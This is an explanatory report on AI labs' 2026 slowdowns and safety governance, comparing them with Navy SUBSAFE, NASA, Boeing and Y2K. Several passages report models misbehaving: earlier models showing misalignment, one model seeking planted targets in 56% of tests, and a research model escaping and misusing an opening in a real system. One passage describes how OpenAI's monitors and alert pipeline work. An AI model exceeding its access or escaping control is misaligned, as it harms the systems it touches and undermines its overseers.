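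Some of the emergency measures became standing rules, much as Microsoft turned its halt into a routine. By November OpenAI was training frontier models without live internet access and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

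### Staff and computing power at OpenAI

OpenAI's changes in staffing are harder to establish. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites one unnamed person who said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. If that is right, it was a large shift within that group, but production engineers are only part of the company. The article also reports, based on five people's accounts, that employees had warned of poor security since before the end of 2022, and that some of them came to believe managers cared more about keeping up with rivals.

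Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told TIME that as part of the slowdown the company had moved a significant amount of computing power and a significant number of researchers to alignment and monitoring. The Deep View's account of the interview gives no percentage for either. Altman said OpenAI made the decision partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because its most powerful models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while advancing faster than it expected. But OpenAI also reportedly broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

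The company did publish a figure for monitoring, which adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and trace its actions. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

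The 20% therefore refers to the resources used to supervise risky work, which rise and fall with the amount of that work. It is not a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and it does not cover research into why models misbehave. A lab that doubled its training with tools would roughly double the resources it uses for monitoring without devoting a larger share of its total resources to safety.

Astra behaved better than an earlier OpenAI model in a company test, but two weeks of hardening during the pauses can explain little of the difference. OpenAI built the test from the hardest exercises in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for those targets in 56% of tests when its safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's behaviour to several long-running projects,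 some of which began with changes to pretraining. The company also designed the test after the incident, and the September escape showed that a research model could still misuse an opening in a real system.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

There is less public evidence about the other large American labs, and it concerns what they said more than any work they stopped. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), which develops the Grok models, supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such support commits a company to very little unless it also reassigns engineers or delays a training run.

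In August, after OpenAI announced that it was deliberately slowing down, the business publication PYMNTS contrasted it with Meta in an article titled *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. A headline is poor evidence of how a company runs its training, and a lab that has published nothing about pauses may still have made some.

Meta does have one direct link to Anthropic's reforms. KTVU reports that the testing firm in Meta's August incident was Irregular, which had also run the test environment in Anthropic's incident. The practices that Anthropic asked its testers to adopt could therefore improve Meta's tests too, if Irregular applies them to all its clients.

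### How large the changes were

Raw numbers make these measures look bigger or smaller than they were, and only some of the measures have a useful denominator. The table uses three months for the "few months" that Amodei says usually separate American labs. The range of six to twelve months is his estimate of American labs' lead over Chinese models.

| Measure | Reported size | Set against | Result |
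|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's move of production engineers, August | A quarter | All its production engineers | 25%, on one unnamed person's word |
| OpenAI's new monitoring | About 20% | Inference compute under monitoring | Share of total compute unknown |
| OpenAI's pause from September | 11 days | A three-month lead | 12% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | A three-month lead | 46% |
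| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | A lead of 6 to 12 months | 12% to 23% |
| Anthropic's staff moves, autumn | Dozens, then more than 100 | Its technical staff | Share unknown |

The significance of Anthropic's staff moves depends partly on the size of its technical staff. One hundred people would be a tenth of a staff of 1,000 but only a fiftieth of a staff of 5,000. Seniority matters too, since a few pretraining leaders may be harder to replace than many junior engineers. Microsoft stopped the work of nearly everyone on Windows, so it didn't need to explain what share of them it had moved.

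Six weeks is close to half of a three-month lead, so Amodei has good reason to call the delay substantial. But starting pretraining later may not delay the release by as much. Researchers can improve the data and the model's design while they wait, and the chips can do other work. A better-prepared run may also need fewer repairs. If the safeguards are not ready by January, however, the delay could be much longer than six weeks.

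### How fast Anthropic was moving

A pause matters less if the work speeds up before or after it. METR, the evaluator that had studied the Hugging Face attack, examined Anthropic's pace at the company's invitation from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave it data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main conclusion, that as of October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

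The central estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though it was much less sure of that share. People still directed this research, mostly using models as assistants.

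Much of the evidence came from models the public had never seen. The Indian Express lists three, which Anthropic finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. Anthropic had switched off its higher-risk training environments during part of this period, so the summer's pauses may have affected particular runs but did not stop the company from finishing new models.

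METR's estimate also suggests that the November delay could slow Anthropic relative to its recent pace, but not return it to its 2025 pace. If the company made no progress for six weeks of a year, the remaining 46 weeks at twice the 2025 speed would still produce as much progress as 92 weeks did then. At METR's lower figure of 1.3 times, they would produce about 60 weeks' worth. The 14-day wait more directly targets what METR believes is the main cause of the acceleration, but it is short and leaves older models available.

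The precise figure is doubtful. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in more open-ended work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. The estimate could also be too low if automating more research speeds up progress further. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had no confidence in that conclusion.

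Commentators disagreed about how surprising the result was. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz called it obvious and noted that six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz conceded that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and no other change of pace.

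Readers cannot settle the matter from the published evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. The argument is plausible, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, as McCandlish acknowledged when he called the information commercially sensitive. Even so, if Anthropic had wanted only to look cautious, it would have had little reason to invite a study that found it speeding up.

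### Whether outsiders can verify a delay

Labs usually keep their planned dates private, so sceptics can question whether an announced delay changed a company's plans. Training runs slip for many reasons, including late chips, poor data and software faults, and a company that already expected to start a run in January could present that date as a safety delay. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, Axios pointed out that the timing of its release had been unclear. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the government about the delay voluntarily, but the official's knowledge of it came from OpenAI.

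A company could have a financial motive for announcing a delay. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's rise does not show why investors bought, and Amodei could hardly have counted on it, but it does mean that the announcement cannot be treated purely as a sacrifice.

Anthropic's side can point to the share prospectus, the document that a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. A prospectus that disclosed the original schedule, or the decision to change it, would be much better evidence than an essay, because it would predate the announcement and American law makes the company liable for materially false statements in it. A firm date for pretraining would largely answer the sceptics, but a general warning that safety work might delay future models would fit almost any schedule. Even a firm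 date would not show why the company missed it or what the staff did with the extra weeks.

An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access close to an employee's, could check those points by reading the internal schedule and watching what the reassigned staff do. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Mowshowitz praises the commitment but believes the labs have not delivered the full access they promised, since they also want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who arrives after a decision may also struggle to establish the original date, because managers may have changed the plan several times before settling on the date they later describe as the original. Labs could avoid that by giving the evaluator a dated copy of each training plan when they adopt it.

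## Who inside a company can stop the work, and how that power is lost

Senior executives announced the pauses of 2026, and presumably wanted them. Stopping work is harder when an engineer or reviewer issues a stop order, an instruction to halt work until a problem is resolved, and the executives would rather carry on. The outcome depends on who pays the objector, who can overrule them, and whether the work needed their approval. The US Navy and NASA have left the fullest public records on this, because both lost crews, and investigators then examined how each organisation had made its decisions.

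### A separate safety body, or safety staff in every team

A company can give responsibility for safety to a separate body with its own budget and a veto over launches, or it can place safety staff inside the teams that build the product.

A product manager has to weigh cost, schedule and safety at once. A missed deadline brings complaints the same day, while a neglected hazard may cause no trouble for years. A separate body, whose reviewers' budgets and promotions do not depend on the launch, can keep a safety requirement in place when a project is late. Its reviewers can also look across teams for components that are safe on their own but fail in combination.

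The argument for putting safety staff inside teams is that they hear about design choices while these are still easy to change, and can often fix faults themselves. Outside reviewers tend to see the work late and depend on what the builders tell them. At an AI lab, a veto over release also comes too late for hazards that arise in training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave speed as a reason for merging the company's safety and research teams in July 2026. In a memo that WIRED obtained, he wrote that demands on safety were growing because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. Charney had made a similar argument for moving Microsoft's security group in 2014.

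### How the Navy certifies a submarine

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent were substandard, which suggests there were more than 400 bad joints aboard. The Navy believes that at least one joint failed, spray short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and ice then blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks. The exact cause is unknown, but the shipyard had found evidence of a serious hazard and had limited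 its testing to keep to the schedule.

The Navy immediately restricted how deep all its submarines could dive. Less than two months later it created the Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE. The programme is deliberately limited to keeping water out of the submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water enters. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor.

Under SUBSAFE, the Navy must certify a submarine before it can operate without restrictions. Workers record each weld, part and test, and sign to confirm that they followed the requirements. The Navy calls these records objective quality evidence. If the evidence is missing, the Navy will not certify the submarine, however good the work was and whoever did it. The same applies to repairs, so anyone who opens up a certified system must document what they disturbed and how they restored it.

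Three offices, each independent of the others, share the decision:

- The programme manager runs the construction or overhaul and answers for its cost and schedule.
- The technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether to allow an exception.
- The safety office audits the work and manages the SUBSAFE rules.

The programme manager, who would gain most from a waiver, cannot grant one and instead presents the evidence to a senior certifying official with the other two offices in the room. Any of the three offices can stop the process until someone resolves the problem, and the official must hear and settle dissenting opinions. If the submarine passes, it goes to sea for trials, then needs a second review before it can operate freely.

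Auditors check samples of the records and the installed equipment on each submarine. They also periodically audit the organisations that do the work, including private shipyards and Navy headquarters. In compulsory annual training, staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. From 1963 until Sullivan's testimony in October 2003 it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. At the earlier rate it would have lost about 13. Sullivan pointed out that Scorpion was not SUBSAFE certified, but said the evidence suggested that SUBSAFE would not have saved it.

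The fall is large, but not all of it can be credited to SUBSAFE. The earlier period includes primitive submarines from before the First World War, and design, navigation and training would have improved anyway. Sullivan excluded the loss of Scorpion from the programme's record because of its probable cause, but he did not exclude from the earlier total any losses that SUBSAFE could not have prevented. He was also the officer responsible for the programme's technical requirements.

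Keeping the programme effective also took continued effort. After a run of faults in the mid-1980s, a senior review found that past success had bred complacency and that some staff had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The independent safety office was not created until September 1985, 22 years after the programme began. The Navy caught the decline before it lost a certified submarine, partly because its auditors were looking for such problems. Even in 2003, Sullivan worried that compulsory staff cuts would leave too few engineers to oversee the work properly.

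### NASA from Challenger to Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching in such cold. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled the engineers. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

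*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, explains how experienced people came to accept damage to the space shuttle's seals. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged it to be within a safe margin, and the shuttle flew again. They then treated the successful flight as evidence that such damage was acceptable, so they judged the next, slightly worse case by a looser standard. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

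The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Self evaluation tool* uses "normalization of deviance" to describe what happens when people knowingly break a limit, suffer no harm, and find the next violation easier. Vaughan's version is more worrying because most of the people she studied thought they were following the rules, so a safety officer who waited for somebody to break a rule would have had no reason to intervene.

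A presidential commission recommended that NASA create a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA created the office within months but did not give its head that authority, and safety staff elsewhere in the agency still depended on other programmes for money. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes what happened next. In 1990 congressional auditors found that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. They recommended central funding, which NASA never introduced. In 1996 NASA began handing shuttle operations to a single contractor, and tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections were eliminated. A review in 1999 found that the shuttle programme was treating past success as a reason to accept more risk. Another review, in 2002, warned that no independent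 safety staff had the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed that each launch require three "keys", one of them held by independent safety staff.

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Engineers assessing the strike wanted pictures of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, but managers decided pictures were unnecessary.

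NASA had told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the Board found that the agency did not work that way. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four safety roles at different levels of the organisation, so he was expected to independently assess his own activities. The shuttle programme manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had a safety staff of one. Programmes "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so the safety experts' jobs depended on the managers they were supposed to question.

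The Board wanted an independent technical authority with complete control over requirements and any waivers, Spaceflight Now reported. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Board member Stephen Turcotte said in Warwick's FlightGlobal article. NASA already had a separate safety office at headquarters, so better placement on the organisation chart would not have been enough. The Board also had no confidence that renewed vigilance after the accident would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

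The investigators had compared NASA with SUBSAFE and with Naval Reactors, the organisation responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion. Naval Reactors had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It makes the engineers who own the technical requirements responsible for safety, rather than a separate safety office. This has the main benefit of placing safety staff among the builders, but the engineers still do not answer to the managers who control cost and schedule. The director serves for at least eight years, which is longer than most disputes over a deadline last. If nobody offers a dissenting view, managers have to criticise the proposal themselves.

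The Board's third comparison was with the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks US Air Force launches. About 2.9% of the Air Force's expendable rockets failed, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The Board credited the checks with significantly reducing engineering errors, but the two groups of launches may also have differed in their rockets and budgets.

NASA did change after Columbia. According to BTW Media, an independent task group judged that it had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations it was supposed to meet before flying again. On the next flight, in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank, and NASA paused again for a redesign, this time before the foam had killed anyone.

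### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Unlike the Navy, which does not lose customers when a submarine is late, Boeing had a direct competitor, Airbus, when it developed the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid them. These employees knew the product well, but this arrangement gave them little protection. The US House transportation committee's investigation, which ended in 2020, cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing also had commercial reasons to treat the changes to the aircraft as minor. It had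 promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because he feared that exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. Pierson was worried about workmanship, not MCAS, and American and Ethiopian investigators later disagreed about whether a manufacturing fault had contributed to the second crash. His case shows how little weight a manager's request to stop carried, but not that a halt would have prevented either crash. Regulators eventually grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States.

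### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it would not grow with OpenAI's computing power. If OpenAI later had ten times as much, the pledged amount would be 2% of the total. The announcement also set no yearly schedule, so managers could delay providing most of the computing power without formally breaking the promise.

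Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Without an audited record of chip use, outsiders can't tell what share the team received. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team.

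In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks) remained. His figure is a critic's estimate and doesn't cover everyone at OpenAI who worked on safety. But the dispute over chips closely resembles NASA's practice of buying safety services, because a team that has to ask for its budget one request at a time has no budget of its own, whatever the company has announced.

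OpenAI later disbanded two more teams. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led its AGI Readiness team, said the company was disbanding the team and moving its members to other groups, according to Fortune (2024). The same article reports that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, a major model, before its launch. OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July, according to Gizmodo.

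Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced his departure the same week. Under the reorganisation that preceded his announcement, the safety teams report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, calls this the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a research leader. The news broke on 10 July, nine days before the alert that exposed the Hugging Face attack, so the reorganisation was not a response to the attack.

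Glaese's background in alignment favours the new structure because she can judge a technical objection herself. The drawback is that she reports to Chen, as the commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* points out, and Chen is responsible for the research that a stop order would interrupt. Either of them could settle a disagreement between safety and research before the chief executive heard of it.

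In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report without asking the company for comment. She later added OpenAI's reply that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

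Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, so they differ mainly over whether those leaders still form a team. Constantin argued that no single team could now see the whole picture. Jain could if all the leaders report to her and she has enough staff to combine their findings. But assessing a risk is different from having the power to halt the work. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews safeguards and advises the company's leaders, with a board committee above them.

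Departures are weaker evidence than reporting lines that safety staff have lost the power to stop work. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four people who left safety and ethics roles that summer, including Heidecke and Achiam. But ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer had also left, so the safety departures were part of a wider turnover. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a lawsuit in which California's attorney general alleged that OpenAI's internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which the state still has to prove.

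The best counterevidence is that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised concerns. Under the merged structure, their objection reached leaders who could stop the release, and those leaders acted on it. They evidently agreed with the objection, so the episode does not show what would have happened if they had wanted to release the model.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Researchers would have to show that the run was safe enough to continue, much as a shipyard has to produce its records before a submarine can dive. However, OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Someone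 would also need the authority to reject the documentation.

### Who decides at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Public documents from the other labs identify who approves a model more clearly than who could stop one against the chief executive's wishes. Anthropic's safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025 gave the main decisions to the chief executive together with a Responsible Scaling Officer. In October 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan to that post, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. He had the seniority and knowledge to be heard, but he was helping to direct the research he might have to halt. Amodei's announcement of the six-week delay confirms that Anthropic's chief executive can postpone a training run. Mathur reports the announcement as Amodei's account of a voluntary company decision, so it doesn't show whether anyone else could postpone one.

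Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal councils review the case for a model's safety once the model approaches a dangerous level of capability. The councils include people from outside the product team, but their independence depends on who appoints the members and whether the members control waivers, and the framework leaves both largely unclear. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from 2025, a leadership team decides whether to approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. The framework commits Meta to stopping development if a model poses a critical risk that the company cannot reduce, but the same leaders would decide whether the risk was critical.

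### Which stop orders are likely to hold

A stop order is most likely to hold when work cannot continue without the objector's approval. A SUBSAFE official who has doubts only has to withhold agreement, whereas the engineers who had doubts about Challenger and Columbia had to persuade managers to change a plan already under way, with incomplete evidence and little time. Control over waivers matters almost as much, because a manager who can relax a requirement does not need to overrule the person enforcing it. Independent funding and job security come next, since they determine whether people keep raising objections after the first few have annoyed their colleagues.

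Whether safety staff sit in a separate department seems to matter less. NASA had a separate safety office when it lost Columbia, while Naval Reactors makes its engineers responsible for safety. The Board also warned against simply adding more checks, because they make an organisation more complex and can themselves cause failures.

This ranking rests on only a few organisations. The Board chose its successful examples because they had good records, and nobody has counted the organisations that had similar structures and failed. Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter, while managers at the time hear many that come to nothing. The evidence about how the power is lost is stronger because it does not depend entirely on hindsight. Reviewers told NASA in 1990, 1999 and 2002 that its safety staff lacked independence, and the agency had still not fixed the problem when Columbia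 was lost.

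## How deadlines and bans moved whole industries: the year 2000 bug and the ozone layer

A stop order inside one company does not stop its competitors. Twice in the late twentieth century, outside pressure made organisations across a whole industry act at about the same time. Computer users fixed how their systems handled dates before the year 2000, and after 1987 chemical companies gave up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

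### How two missing digits broke a calculation

Early programmers stored 1966 as 66 because computer memory was expensive. A byte, enough for one character, cost about $1 in a large IBM machine of the early 1960s, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a February 1999 report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Programmers knew the shortcut would fail in 2000 but did not expect their programs to last that long. Newer programs kept the two-digit format so that they could exchange data with older ones.

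Suppose a customer put $1,000 into a savings account in 1998 at 5% simple interest, and the bank's program calculates the interest in 2000. If the program stores years as four digits, it subtracts 1998 from 2000, gets two years, and pays $100. If it stores only the last two digits, it subtracts 98 from 0, gets minus 98 years, and takes $4,900 from the customer. A program that ignored the minus sign would pay the customer $4,900, or perhaps close the account because it appeared to have been inactive for 98 years.

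A program that crashed was often less dangerous than one that kept running, because technicians could see that something was wrong. A program that kept running could pass wrong balances into other companies' systems for weeks before anyone noticed. The fault also appeared before 2000 in programs that handled later dates. For example, shops' machines rejected credit cards that expired in 2000 because the machines read the year as 1900. In one survey of 128 large American companies, 7% had run into such problems by December 1997, and 37% by the following March.

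### How organisations repaired it

Repair began with an inventory of every program and device that handled dates. Many organisations found that their equipment lists were wrong or did not exist. The Senate committee cited an estimate of 36 million programs worldwide, written in more than 500 programming languages. With so many languages in use, no single tool could find all the dates. Chips inside lifts, pipelines and medical devices were even harder to reach.

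Nobody had time to repair everything, so managers sorted systems by how much damage a failure would do. Programmers could fix the important ones by widening every year to four digits, which was thorough but meant changing stored records too. An easier method, windowing, kept two digits and added a rule for reading them, such as treating 00 to 49 as the 2000s and 50 to 99 as the 1900s. This only postponed the problem, and two systems with different cut-off years could misread each other's dates. Some organisations set their computers' clocks back instead.

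Testers then moved a system's clock forward to see what happened. When an international food retailer tried this in one shop, the computers shut everything down within five minutes, including the security systems, the temperature controls and the safes. Companies also had to test their connections to one another. Twenty-eight American securities firms and 13 exchanges did this in July 1998, rehearsing a full cycle of trades across a simulated New Year.

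Finally, companies planned for failures the tests had missed. They arranged to work by hand if computers failed and put extra technicians on duty for the night. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, planned to increase its supply of banknotes by about 14% in case worried customers withdrew cash.

### Who made companies act

The deadline alone did not make companies act. In 1993 Peter de Jager, a technology consultant, published a warning called "Doomsday 2000". According to Slate, he complained that when he asked professional audiences who was working on the problem, it was a good result if one person in ten was. As late as February 1999, the Senate committee found that many company boards still regarded the problem as a technical matter that did not need executives' attention.

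Banks had the least choice about preparing for the year 2000 bug. In June 1996 their regulators issued a joint statement strongly encouraging them to be testing their most important systems by the end of 1998, and later gave more detailed guidance. Examiners then visited the banks and rated their preparations. The Senate committee reported that about 95% of the institutions examined were satisfactory and fewer than 1% unsatisfactory. The ratings were confidential, but the regulators had to publish any formal enforcement action, so a bank that fell far behind risked public embarrassment as well as an order. Two regulators issued cease-and-desist orders against one group, Putnam-Greene Financial Corporation, for inadequate preparation.

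The government put pressure on other public companies mainly through disclosure. In 1997, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, believed that existing law and investors' reactions would be enough. Senator Robert Bennett, who led the Senate's inquiries, disagreed and introduced a bill to make companies disclose their readiness. The SEC's staff issued guidance, and the share of annual reports containing the phrase "Year 2000" rose from 10% in early 1997 to 70% in 1998. But many companies used the phrase without telling investors anything useful, and as of April 1998, nearly half of the 250 largest had disclosed nothing meaningful about their progress.

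The SEC tightened its guidance that summer. Its *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998) required companies to judge how serious their Year 2000 problems were as if they had done nothing to prevent them. Managers could no longer keep quiet on the grounds that repairs were cheap or nearly finished. They had to describe the company's readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, wrote to executives at more than 9,000 companies about the new guidance (*Chairman Levitt Sends Letter to Public Companies re Year 2000 Disclosure*, 1998). Six months later, the committee was still disappointed by the quality of the disclosures.

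Large companies put pressure on their suppliers because their own repairs could not protect them from somebody else's failure. A Ford executive called this dependence on the supply chain the company's greatest risk, according to Computerworld's *US State Department Y2K failures inevitable*. Weil (1998) reported in *Automakers get a jump start on Y2K compliance with trade group* that Ford and its main competitors sent a single, jointly agreed questionnaire to 125,000 suppliers. Each supplier then had only one form to fill in, and could not play one carmaker off against another. The department store chain Sears classed 18% of its 5,000 electronically linked vendors as critical. Vendors that failed this kind of review could lose the business permanently.

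Auditors and insurers added to the pressure. *Comparing Y2K and Climate Change* (Harihareswara, 2019), a short review of academic studies, found that both seem to have mattered a great deal, along with regulators and industry groups. Harihareswara, who had spent only a few hours on the question, doubted that public panic was what made managers act. The Senate committee's evidence suggests that reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) also added pressure, by excluding year 2000 losses from their contracts.

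Small firms felt much less of this pressure. A 1998 survey by a small-business association found that two-fifths of small firms knew about the problem and planned to do nothing before 2000. The research company Gartner expected 15% of companies in insurance, banking and a few other fields to suffer at least one critical failure, against 66% in fields such as education, healthcare and farming. The uneventful New Year suggests that these forecasts were too high. But the order of the industries is still informative, because Gartner based it on how far companies had got with their preparations, and the committee also concluded that heavily regulated industries were generally ahead.

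### Koskinen's council

In 1998, President Bill Clinton appointed John Koskinen, a former senior budget official, to coordinate the American response to the year 2000 bug. Koskinen had little power to give private companies orders. He identified 25 fields in which failures would seriously harm the country, such as electricity, water treatment and pharmaceuticals. He then persuaded a national trade association in each field to run a working group with the relevant government agency. Several associations objected that their work was lobbying and writing policy papers, and that they had never organised operations.

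Koskinen relied heavily on people's reluctance to look unprepared. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*, he recalled inviting every US state to send its year 2000 coordinator to a meeting, knowing that a governor without a coordinator would quickly appoint one. He told company presidents that they did not need to understand the problem, only to ask about progress at every senior meeting, so that the people responsible would want to have something to report. From January 1999 he pressed the working groups to publish quarterly progress reports. The oil and gas industry worried that admitting it was 40% finished would cause panic. Koskinen replied that people would trust such a figure, since anyone who wanted to lie would claim to have finished.

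He took the same approach abroad. With the help of Pakistan's ambassador, he invited governments to a meeting at the United Nations in December 1998, and more than 100 sent delegates. He estimated that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. About 170 countries attended a second meeting in June 1999, and by then nearly all had begun a serious national effort.

### The law that let rivals share repairs

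Soon after Koskinen started, finance and telecommunications companies told him that their lawyers had forbidden them to exchange information about the problem. A company that told a rival a product worked might be sued if the product then failed, and competitors who met to compare repairs might be charged with breaking antitrust law, which forbids companies to conspire against competition. Koskinen asked Congress to deal with this before anything else, and the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) became law on 19 October 1998.

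The Act protected companies in four ways:

- Anyone who sued over a false statement about year 2000 readiness had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the statement was important and that its maker knew it was false, meant to deceive or recklessly ignored the truth. An honest mistake was not enough.
- A plaintiff generally could not use a company's written readiness disclosure in court to prove that what it said was true. This protected a company that admitted to a fault.
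- Federal agencies could ask companies for information on special terms. They had to keep the answers confidential, and nobody could use those answers in a civil lawsuit.
- Antitrust law did not apply to agreements made solely to prevent year 2000 failures or to share information about them.

Each protection had limits. The Act left regulators free to enforce the law, and it did not protect false statements in SEC filings or claims made in advertisements to consumers. The antitrust exemption expired in July 2001 and did not cover agreements to boycott anyone, divide a market, or fix prices or output. Competitors could tell each other how to repair a product but could not agree to make less of it, and an agreement among AI labs to slow down would be closer to an agreement to cut output.

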